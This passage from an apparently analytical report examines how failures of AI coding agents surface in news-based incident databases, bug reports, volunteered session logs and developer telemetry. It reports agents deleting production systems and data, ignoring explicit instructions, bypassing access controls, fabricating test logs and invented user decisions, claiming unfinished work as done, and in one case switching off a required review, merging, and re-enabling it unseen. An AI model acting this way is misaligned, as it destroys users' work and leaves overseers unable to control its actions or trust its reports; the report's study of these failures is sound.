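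He found the failure himself while the agent was still working, and the public record is mainly his own write-up. He took much of the blame, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. Crane, whose agent had made a similar mistake, mostly blamed the companies that sold him the tools. Causes assigned to incidents from such accounts will therefore partly reflect how willing the victims are to accept blame.

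### The dispute over Amazon's outage

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service stopped working for 13 hours. The public learned of AI's possible role only in 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four unnamed people. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, they said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

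Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had given a role the wrong access permissions. It said the event was extremely limited and affected one tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The two sides' accounts of the December outage contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. An agent may have deleted the environment, and someone may also have given it permissions it shouldn't have had. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the report said that the tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve their changes.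 Amazon confirms that it has since made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the usual test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system's behaviour. They warn that this is sometimes impossible to establish. If the report about Kiro is right, the agent's deletion and the faulty permissions were both necessary for the outage, so calling it just "AI error" or just "human error" would leave out one of the causes.

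It would be more useful to know how often Kiro and human engineers each make such a change when they have those permissions. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, but that doesn't mean it would happen equally often. The company may have the records needed to compare them, but it also sells Kiro. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage and never published it.

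Amazon's staff presumably noticed the outage quickly, but outsiders heard about the agent only because employees talked to a newspaper. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. If so, customer reports would never have revealed this failure.

A company's internal explanation of an incident can change, as a later case at Amazon shows. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan, citing CNBC, writes that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was something other than AI. It is unclear from public reports whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

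### How press reports become database entries

The AI Incident Database collects cases like these so others can learn from them. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The word "alleged" matters because the editors work from public material and usually can't inspect the system.

An entry normally begins when a contributor reads a news article about an incident and submits it. Editors decide whether the incident meets the definition and whether it is already on the list. They then add a title, a date, a short description and the names of the companies and victims involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, whose authors include the database's founder, counts 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors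 submit what they come across rather than searching systematically, although some use keyword alerts or translation tools.

The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS case as *Incident 1469*, with three press reports and a link to Crane's post. At least two of the reports retell that post, so they aren't independent confirmation of it. The incident's automated classification is a lack of capability or robustness, with AI as the main cause. This classification leaves out the broad token and the missing delay, although the written description mentions the token and Railway's repairs.

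The other large public list, the OECD's incident monitor, automatically groups related news articles and uses language models to classify them. It can record articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events. Its PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that still lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page uses the same phrase for the Replit case, although Lemkin got his data back. Dramatic first reports attract more attention than later corrections, so an entry can preserve an early, exaggerated estimate of the harm.

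### What this process selects for

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. The first four correspond roughly to the detection steps. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. The incidents most likely to pass are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously connected to AI, with victims who speak English and can make themselves heard.

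The named victims in this section fit that description. Lemkin had a following, Grigorev wrote publicly about his mistake, and Crane ended his post by inviting reporters to contact him. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that press-based lists favour emotional stories about individuals, and a case can take weeks or months to appear on them.

Failures that someone catches in time rarely become news. An executive at CodeRabbit, a company that sells code reviews, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but would have brought down the company's live database. Nobody deployed it, so there was no outage. CodeRabbit also examined 470 proposed changes to public software projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. The company profits from such findings. Even if the ratio is right, few of those problems would make the news on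 their own.

Slow harm is also less likely to become public. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that gradual effects such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. For agents, the equivalent might be a program that becomes a little harder to maintain every week until nobody can repair it.

All the cases here involve coding agents, but this doesn't mean that browsing and business agents fail less often. A deleted database is sudden and visible, and its owner often knows which tool was running. A person whose browsing agent books a slightly worse train may never find out, and a customer whose claim a business agent wrongly rejects may blame the company's policy. If these failures each harm many people slightly, none of those people has much reason to contact a journalist.

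The number of entries is also a poor guide to how often agents fail. Paeth and colleagues explain that their database can group repeats of the same failure as "variants" of the first case, which keeps the list readable but hides how many there were. A single broad entry can also cover many cases. In a test on chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite stories, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

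Changes in the number of reports over time are no easier to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI produces more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. PC Gamer's headline on PocketOS began with "Here we go again", and editors may turn down further stories of the same kind. Fewer reports could therefore mean that agents had improved or that journalists had lost interest.

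Comparisons between companies have the same problem. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US financial regulator, except Google's parent Alphabet. OpenAI's products may be less reliable, but it also has over a billion users and constant press attention, and either would raise the count even if its products were as reliable as those of other companies.

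Lists built from press reports also lack the material needed to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases don't contain activity logs, details of the system or the tools an agent could use. For the Replit case, that material would include Lemkin's exact instructions, the results of the database queries and the commands that followed. Users who report bugs directly to software projects sometimes include these details, and the developer may have them even when the user doesn't.

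## Bug reports and volunteered session logs

Most people whose agents fail never talk to a journalist, but many can file a bug report. Several makers of coding agents keep public issue trackers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with an account can open an "issue", describe a problem and attach evidence. Some developers also publish logs of their own sessions, including uneventful ones. Two large studies from 2026, one of issues and one of logs, got very different results for how serious agent failures usually are.

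### What people report as bugs

Most bug reports describe ordinary software faults. Zhang and Uddin (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined more than 3,800 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The most common symptoms were failed requests to another program or service (18.3%), problems with the terminal window (14%) and commands that didn't work (12.7%). Anyone looking for agent failures such as deleted databases has to search through thousands of these reports.

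*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched for safety failures in 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on each issue, which narrowed the set to 789. The first author and two annotators then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs without operational consequences. They confirmed 547 safety failures, about 3% of the original issues. The filtering favoured certainty over completeness, so it probably missed some real failures that users had described badly.

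They sorted the failures into 33 types. The most common ones are below, and the shares overlap because one issue can have several types.

| Type | What the agent did | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | Got around access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
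| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the project's state or earlier rules | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claimed to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

"Deception" and "fabrication" describe what the agent wrote. Al Hasan and Biswas don't claim to know what it intended.

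A single report can cover several of these types. One developer asked an agent to patch a live web service and told it to add new code without touching the existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the system wouldn't start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the change, but it hadn't. It had also added a software library that didn't work in that environment, which crashed the live system.

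Al Hasan and Biswas rated each failure from 1 to 5. Level 5, critical, means immediate and irreversible harm, and level 4, high, means severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to repair. Level 3 covers silent damage, such as switching off a security check to get rid of an error message. The lowest two levels are for code that is harder to maintain and for trivial matters of style. The researchers rated 150 of the 547 failures critical and 176 high, about 60% in total.

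One of the critical failures began when a developer asked Claude Code to set up a database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The data took up only 35 megabytes, but the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created unnecessary duplicates of other services. It gave no warning, and the job appeared to have succeeded. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

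For those six months, the developer didn't know there was anything to report, and noticed only because the bill was so large. Someone whose agent picks a database that costs $10 a month too much may never look into it. Only two of the 547 issues are labeled as excessive cloud resources, which could mean that agents rarely make this mistake or that few users check for it.

Bug reports are weaker evidence about causes. Reporters often leave out the exact prompt, and few attach a record of what the agent did internally. Al Hasan and Biswas list "instruction prioritization failure" as a factor in 44.6% of cases, but the label means little more than that the agent didn't give an instruction enough weight. Some of their evidence comes from confessions by the agents. In one report, an agent that had invented a history of code changes later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. This is no better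 as evidence of a cause than the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked". The researchers examined only 15 issues to separate failures of the model from failures of the software around it, and attributed nine to the model.

The number of reports doesn't show whether agents are getting safer. The failure labels that Al Hasan and Biswas assigned roughly doubled from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then varied between 99 and 182 a month for the rest of the year. Trackers have grown much larger since then. The researchers' examples from Claude Code's tracker, which they consulted in January 2026, go up to number 16,518. By November, *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of how people describe losing control of coding agents, included number 92,911. GitHub numbers proposed code changes in the same series, so not every number is a bug report. Trackers also don't count sessions, so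 the growth could simply reflect more users.

### 134 issues and no papers

Al Hasan and Biswas also compared the 547 issues with 185 research papers. Destructive operations appear in 134 of the issues and in none of the papers. Because of how they selected the papers, this difference doesn't show that ordinary use finds failures that researchers miss.

They began with 68,816 papers that 22 leading conferences and journals published between January 2020 and December 2025. They kept papers with a safety-related term in the title or abstract, then narrowed these to the 2,302 that also had a term related to code. Three language models judged whether each paper was mainly about code generation, which left 462. The researchers read these, kept 148, and found 37 more by following citations.

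This procedure excludes most designed field experiments. The office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a Claude model to run didn't involve generating code, and Kapoor and colleagues published their open-world evaluations in 2026, after the search period. Much of the research before 2025 also dealt with models that only suggested code for a person to use. These models couldn't run commands, so researchers had no destructive operations to find, such as deleting a folder.

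A zero in this comparison also may not mean that no research exists. The category "insecure practices" has 41 issues and no papers, and its example is SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers insert their own commands into a database query. Yet Al Hasan and Biswas elsewhere cite "extensive work" on security flaws in AI-written code, including SQL injection. The zeros must depend partly on how they assigned papers to categories.

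Other failures appear in more papers than issues. For example, models sometimes write code that loads a software package that doesn't exist, which six papers report but only one issue does. In one of those papers, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found more than 205,000 different invented package names. Users may not bother to report an invented package because the installation fails at once and the agent tries something else. But researchers had good reason to study the failure, because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

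Al Hasan and Biswas caution that counts of papers and counts of issues aren't comparable frequencies. One paper can describe thousands of failures, and a hundred issues can describe the same failure. Their result shows that little of the research they reviewed concerns agents that damage the systems they work on. It doesn't show whether field experiments would have found those failures, which would require examining such experiments.

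### Logs that developers volunteered

Logs also include sessions that nobody would have filed a bug report about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories (project folders on GitHub), covering September 2024 to April 2026. Most came from developers who used SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as files, and published those files with their code. The other 5,785 came from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection.

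Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer visibly pushed back, for example by correcting the agent or complaining. They call each of these failures an episode. In one, a developer asked whether a web page could have pagination, and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, which showed that the agent had misunderstood.

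OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes with supporting quotations. It then checked each one against its quotations and kept 16,118. Many of the discarded episodes concerned something the developer never complained about. Others concerned apparently missing work that the agent might have done outside the recorded chat. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

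The researchers identified seven forms of failure. An episode can have more than one.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.33% | Turning a deliberately small database change into a large one |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Building endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Declaring ten out of ten tasks complete just before the feature fails |
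| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | Adding a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming old settings for errors in the current files |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changing the shape of a slide when asked why it looks that way |
| Botching a command | 2.87% | Using a symbol that the command line doesn't accept |

Breaking instructions is also the most common failure in the session logs, with almost the same share as in the bug reports. Because the researchers collected the two samples so differently, this is good evidence that the failure occurs in ordinary work and is not just something angry users tend to report. It is weaker evidence that agents break instructions more often than they write bad code, because a developer can easily object when an agent ignores a sentence they have just typed, but may fix a small coding error without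 mentioning it.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to undo. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of these affected systems outside the project. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration in ways that replaced, or risked replacing, the database of user accounts. The developer, who had to restore the configuration by hand, said the changes had destroyed earlier users' data. In other cases, agents published a release without confirmation or rewrote a project's saved history and deleted unsaved work.

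The figure of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of the 100 episodes they checked, and a random hundred would probably contain no hard-to-reverse case. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. However, 2% of 16,118 episodes would be 322 cases instead of 11. Such damage is therefore a small share of the episodes, but the exact figure of 0.07% is not reliable.

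Tang and colleagues also report that 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution required the developer to push back. This is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, because the definition of an episode excludes most self-corrections. If an agent repairs its mistake before the developer objects, the repair doesn't count as an episode.

Sessions in the same repository weren't independent. A session had at least one episode 52% of the time if the previous session had one, and 34% of the time if it didn't.

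#### Changes over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 user messages fell by about 0.8 a month. Agents probably improved over this period, but the mix of sessions also changed. Later months had more sessions from command-line tools, where developers type instructions in a text window, and fewer from code editors. Command-line sessions have about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in editors, so this shift alone would have lowered the average.

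Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work also became a smaller share of episodes, while violated instructions and misreported work became a larger one. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more failures. For example, if 30 of 100 failures in one month involve violated instructions and 24 of 60 do in a later month, the share rises from 30% to 40% while the number falls.

The rise in agents disobeying instructions is statistically significant in editors and command-line tools separately. The rise in misreporting is significant only when data from both kinds of tool are combined, so it is less certain. Tang and colleagues suggest that companies train agents on results that are easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests, and obedience and honest reporting are harder to reward. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with their logs, which contain no information about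 how the models were trained.

#### Causes that the log doesn't reveal

The cause couldn't be determined from the log in 26.85% of episodes. The share is close to half for faulty code and for misreported work. When an agent says an upload succeeded and the developer replies that it failed, the log shows that something went wrong, but it may not show whether the agent misread an error message, skipped the upload or sent the file to the wrong place.

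Another 36.49% of episodes have the label "instruction-following failure". Tang and colleagues use it when an agent disobeys a clear instruction and nothing in the conversation explains why, so it describes the failure more than it explains it. Together, the two labels cover 63% of episodes. The model's cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

Some causes are visible in the logs. In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread what the developer wanted, the request had left out something important. In 41.01% of the wrong diagnoses, the agent had acted before gathering enough information about the project. A company could make agents ask more questions or read more files before acting, then test in an experiment whether these errors become less common.

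### Other findings from the same logs

SWE-chat supplied 28% of Tang and colleagues' sessions, so their results aren't independent of Baumann and colleagues' results. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had studied different people. Tang and colleagues did repeat one comparison without SWE-chat. Broken instructions made up 49% of episodes in command-line tools and 32% in editors across all sessions, compared with 45% and 32% in SpecStory's sessions alone.

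The two studies also show that the measured failure rate depends heavily on how a study defines failure. SWE-chat users objected in about half of all turns, but Tang and colleagues found only about one episode for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions, even though roughly 70% of those sessions came from SWE-chat. One reason is that several complaints about the same mistake can count as a single episode. Tang and colleagues also left out objections that didn't hold up the work.

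Users sometimes push back when the agent hasn't failed. Finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of user interruptions. A user who rejects a plan before the agent has changed any files is supervising it as its makers intended.

Users have to catch many misunderstandings themselves, because Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores. Most often, the user ended the session before the agent produced anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

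Results from this collection have changed considerably as it has grown:

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Share of sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 69% |
| Share of agent-written code that users kept | 44% | 59% |
| Security vulnerabilities per line in almost entirely agent-written work, compared with human-written work | about 9 times as many | 3.8 times as many |

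The vulnerability figure fell by more than half between April and September, so the April figure can't be treated as a general fact about coding agents. Agents may have improved in those five months, but the new participants may also have used them differently. About 16% of the sessions still come from one repository owned by Entire, the company that makes the logging tool.

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research lab Transluce had a language model compare what agents told users with the results of the commands the agents ran, so finding a failure didn't depend on a user objecting. The researchers looked for overselling, which means making work sound more complete or better tested than it was, and for evasion of reviews and other checks. They counted a case as severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious. They found severe overselling in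 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe evasion in 1.9% of 4,990.

One of their examples shows how a search for pushback can miss a failure. An agent needed a reviewer's approval to add its changes to the main version of a project. It switched off the requirement, added the changes and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that it was merging the changes, and the user had no chance to object first. In another example, an agent asked its user 16 questions through a broken tool and received 16 empty answers. It then recorded a list of decisions that the user had supposedly made, and the user later asked where the answers had come from.

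The rates depend heavily on whose sessions the researchers examine. In Transluce's own traffic, the same method found severe overselling in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions and no severe evasion in 3,671. In SWE-chat, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* suggests that this user's projects may have had more explicit review rules to break. A project with no review rules would have an evasion rate of zero, even with the same agent.

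### Why bug reports look so much worse than logs

About 60% of the failures in the bug reports that Al Hasan and Biswas studied were severe, while 0.07% of Tang and colleagues' episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Part of the difference must be that people are more likely to report severe failures than minor ones, but the two percentages also measure different things.

The 60% includes harm that people could repair with enough work, but the 0.07% doesn't. A fairer comparison would be between only the critical bug reports and the hard-to-reverse episodes, or between the high and critical reports together and all episodes that damaged a system. For each comparison, one can calculate how selective users' reporting would have to be to explain the whole gap.

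In the logs, 1,372 episodes involved damage and 14,746 didn't, a ratio of about 1 to 11. Among the bug reports, 326 failures were high or critical in severity and 221 weren't, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Users would have to report damaging failures about 16 times as often as other failures to turn the first ratio into the second.

| Bug reports | Session logs | How much likelier users would have to be to report the serious failures |
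|---|---|---|
| Critical: 27% | Hard to reverse: 0.07% | about 550 times |
| Critical: 27% | Hard to reverse, if the true share were 2%: 2% | about 19 times |
| High or critical: 60% | Any damage: 8.5% | about 16 times |

A factor of 16 is easy to believe, because a good bug report takes time to write and someone who has lost a day's work has much more reason to write one than someone who had to repeat an instruction. A factor of 550 would be more surprising, but it depends on the 11 uncertain cases.

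Even the factor of 16 probably overstates how selective users are, because the researchers did some of the selecting. Al Hasan and Biswas removed bugs without operational consequences, many of which might have counted as lost effort in the other study. They read the final 789 issues and discarded 242. If all 242 were minor agent failures, including them would lower the severe share from 60% to 41%. Language models had already discarded 15,797 issues, and the published counts don't show how many of those were minor agent failures.

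The severity scales differ too. Al Hasan and Biswas give a forged history of code changes as an example of high severity. Tang and colleagues would probably class it as a loss of trust if the project's files were intact. Al Hasan and Biswas also rate the deletion of thousands of lines of working code as critical, and give the example of an agent that deleted 3,421 lines during an eight-hour session. On Tang and colleagues' scale, the same deletion would count as easy to reverse if the developer had a saved copy.

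A bug report often covers a whole session, while Tang and colleagues split sessions into separate episodes. Suppose an agent ignores nine small instructions and then destroys a database. If the user files one report about the session, 100% of the reports from it are severe. Splitting the session's log could produce ten episodes, of which 10% are severe.

People also write bug reports after they know what damage the failure did, while the model that read the logs had to judge the damage from the conversation. The developer with the $2,400 cloud bill apparently didn't complain during the session, so a log of it would have contained no pushback and yielded no episode.

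All these differences make the bug reports look worse than the logs, so selective reporting by users accounts for only part of the gap. Researchers could measure that part directly by following users whose sessions are logged and checking which agent failures they report.

Severe failures can occur in a tiny share of sessions and still be numerous. The 11 hard-to-reverse cases amount to about one in 1,900 sessions. At 40 million sessions a week, that rate would produce about 21,000 cases. This is a very rough extrapolation from volunteers, and many people who now use agents don't write software. But even a rate a hundred times lower would produce about 210 cases a week, more than the 150 critical failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed in their whole collection.

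### Failures that appear in neither source

Both studies draw on what people chose to make public. Tang and colleagues' sessions all come from public repositories, and companies often deal with failures internally or through the agent maker's support staff. The volunteers' logs are also a tiny fraction of total use. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied the computing demands of GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, using a June 2026 sample of 13 million sessions, more than 600 times as many as Tang and colleagues had.

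Company projects could have more failures or fewer. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents might struggle with old, undocumented company code but do better with well-organised internal software. Companies may also give agents access to more valuable systems, but have more people and procedures to stop a bad change.

When a developer fixes an agent's mistake without comment, the bug tracker contains no report of it and the session log contains no complaint. Users in SWE-chat kept only about 59% of the code that agents wrote; they or the agents discarded the rest. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 places where a person had deleted agent-written code, and in 92 of them nothing similar appeared in the finished work. Some of that code may have been a useful experiment, but presumably some was wrong, and developers found deleting it quicker than explaining the problem to the agent.

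Failures can also go undetected because the developer never sends another message. The user wrote only one message in at least half of the Codex sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. Such a session can't contain pushback, so the method would find no episodes in it even if the agent had got everything wrong. The method will miss more failures if people give agents longer tasks and check in less often. Transluce's method can find some of these failures by comparing the agent's claims with the results of its commands, but only if the log contains evidence of the problem. The log of the Azure session, for example, may have contained no evidence that $375 a month was too much.

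Volunteered session logs almost entirely lack agents that do work other than programming. SpecStory and Entire save sessions alongside a project's code, which suits programmers but not someone who uses an agent to book travel or answer customers' emails. A customer who doesn't get a refund from a company's agent has no session log to publish. They can complain to the company, which may have a complete record of what the agent did but has no obligation to publish it.

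## What AI developers record and what they disclose

An agent's requests to a model normally go to computers that the model's developer runs or controls. The developer can therefore count uses, including those by people who never complain, publish a log or talk to a journalist. How much it learns depends on how long it keeps the records, who may read them and whether anyone does. Outsiders learn only what the developer chooses or is legally required to disclose.

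### Anthropic's count of agent actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it studied API use one tool call at a time.

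A Claude model classified 998,481 randomly chosen calls, using context that included the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

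None of these figures is a failure rate, because whether an action can be undone doesn't determine whether it was wrong. An email that can't be taken back, for example, may be exactly what the customer wanted. Still, the 0.8% isn't negligible, since it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. At the rough figure of 1.6 billion agent actions a week from the start of this report, it would mean about 13 million irreversible actions a week.

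Because Anthropic can't join the API calls into sessions, it also can't tell how many sessions include an irreversible action. Suppose every session has 40 calls. If each call has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of sessions (1 − 0.992⁴⁰) contain at least one irreversible call. If all the irreversible calls come from sessions that make no other kind of call, such as sessions that just send out invoices, the share is 0.8%.

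The data also omits what happened after each call. A command to delete a table might look reasonable given the conversation up to that point. If the customer objected a minute later, or the agent falsely claimed to have restored the table, the evidence would be in later requests that Anthropic can't connect to the first.

The human involvement figure is an upper limit, because when Anthropic checked the classifications by hand on data it could inspect, the model was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. However, a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. Involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

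New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking actions beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. A user who steps in afterward can still undo a bad edit, but not a sent email.

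#### What the privacy rules remove

Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the API calls behind these figures. They saw clusters of similar actions, each with a description and average scores that Claude had assigned. One of the highest-risk clusters, with a risk score of 6 out of 10, involved hidden code for stealing the keys that programs use as passwords. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests, but it can't be sure. It also can't tell whether agents that ordered financial trades were making real ones.

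The company drops any cluster with too few calls or customers, so that nobody can identify a customer from it. This makes the method poor at finding rare failures. If agents had wrongly wiped the databases of a few customers in the sample, those calls would have disappeared from the results or ended up in a bigger cluster about database maintenance.

Anthropic originally presented Anthropic Insights, then called Clio, as a way to find patterns without knowing in advance what to look for. That would be valuable for discovering new failure modes, but the tool has a minimum cluster size, so it can only reveal patterns that many people share.

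### Newer studies, and a first look from outside

The June 2026 study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions went further and tried to measure outcomes. Anthropic had a model judge whether each session achieved what the user wanted. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the task. Among users with at least an intermediate grasp of their task, 28 to 33% of sessions were verified successes, while 91 to 92% were at least partly successful. Roughly 60% of their sessions were therefore at least partly successful but not verified, either because the work was incomplete or because nothing in the transcript proved it was right. This group could include many cases where the agent reported unfinished work as done, as well as good work that nobody tested.

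In OpenAI's study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues also used automated classifiers so that researchers didn't read users' messages. They estimated task difficulty from a random 0.1% of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Their four main findings cover who uses Codex, what they use it for and how intensively, but not how often it fails. Two of the authors are university academics who worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI.

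Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial that gave outside researchers more independence. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the non-profit evaluator METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but the company kept the right to review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse Claude.

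The groups wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The groups then received categories of answers and the size of each, but never saw the conversations. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and nobody can check them against the original text. Anthropic had the groups practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude data. Anthropic removed all the results for one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model.

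Anthropic warns in its appendix to the report (2026) that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if it is asked what went wrong and isn't allowed to answer "nothing". With 250,000 conversations and a true failure rate of 1%, the results would include 247,500 conversations with trivial or imaginary faults.

None of the three groups set out to measure agent failures. Stanford asked where collaboration between people and AI breaks down, but its data came from chats. METR had Claude Code sessions but used them to study time savings. The trial also left out everyone on Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API plans, which excluded, for example, customer service agents run by companies.

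Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per category, which will better protect users from exposure but make rare failures even harder to see.

### Two periods when Claude got worse

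Claude's quality declined in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Both times, Anthropic eventually published a postmortem explaining what had gone wrong and how it had found out. These postmortems are the most detailed public descriptions of how a developer with access to its own records diagnoses a fault.

#### August and September 2025

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's system started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could accept longer texts, according to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

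Two other faults appeared in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused errors in code. The other came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and could make the system discard the most likely next word.

By the rule of three, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests has a 95% chance of occurring at least once within 375 requests, and Anthropic must have received that many almost immediately. Noticing the fault and attributing it to a cause took longer. Complaints didn't surge until 24 days later, and the company needed another six days to correct the routing.

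A user who gets one poor answer has no reason to suspect that the request went to the wrong server, because models give poor answers anyway. The three infrastructure bugs that affected Claude also caused different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a confusing mix of reports". Complaints surged on the day of the server change, but Anthropic had no good way to match online complaints with recent changes and didn't connect the two at first.

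Anthropic's own tests missed the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", in a passage quoted in the programmer Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. It adds that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A social media post could therefore alert the company to a problem without giving its engineers a conversation to examine, which a report through the product could provide.

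The compiler fault was hard to study even with full access. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. InfoQ quotes a commenter struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which suggests that a small planned test might have caught at least the compiler fault before any customer did.

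#### March and April 2026

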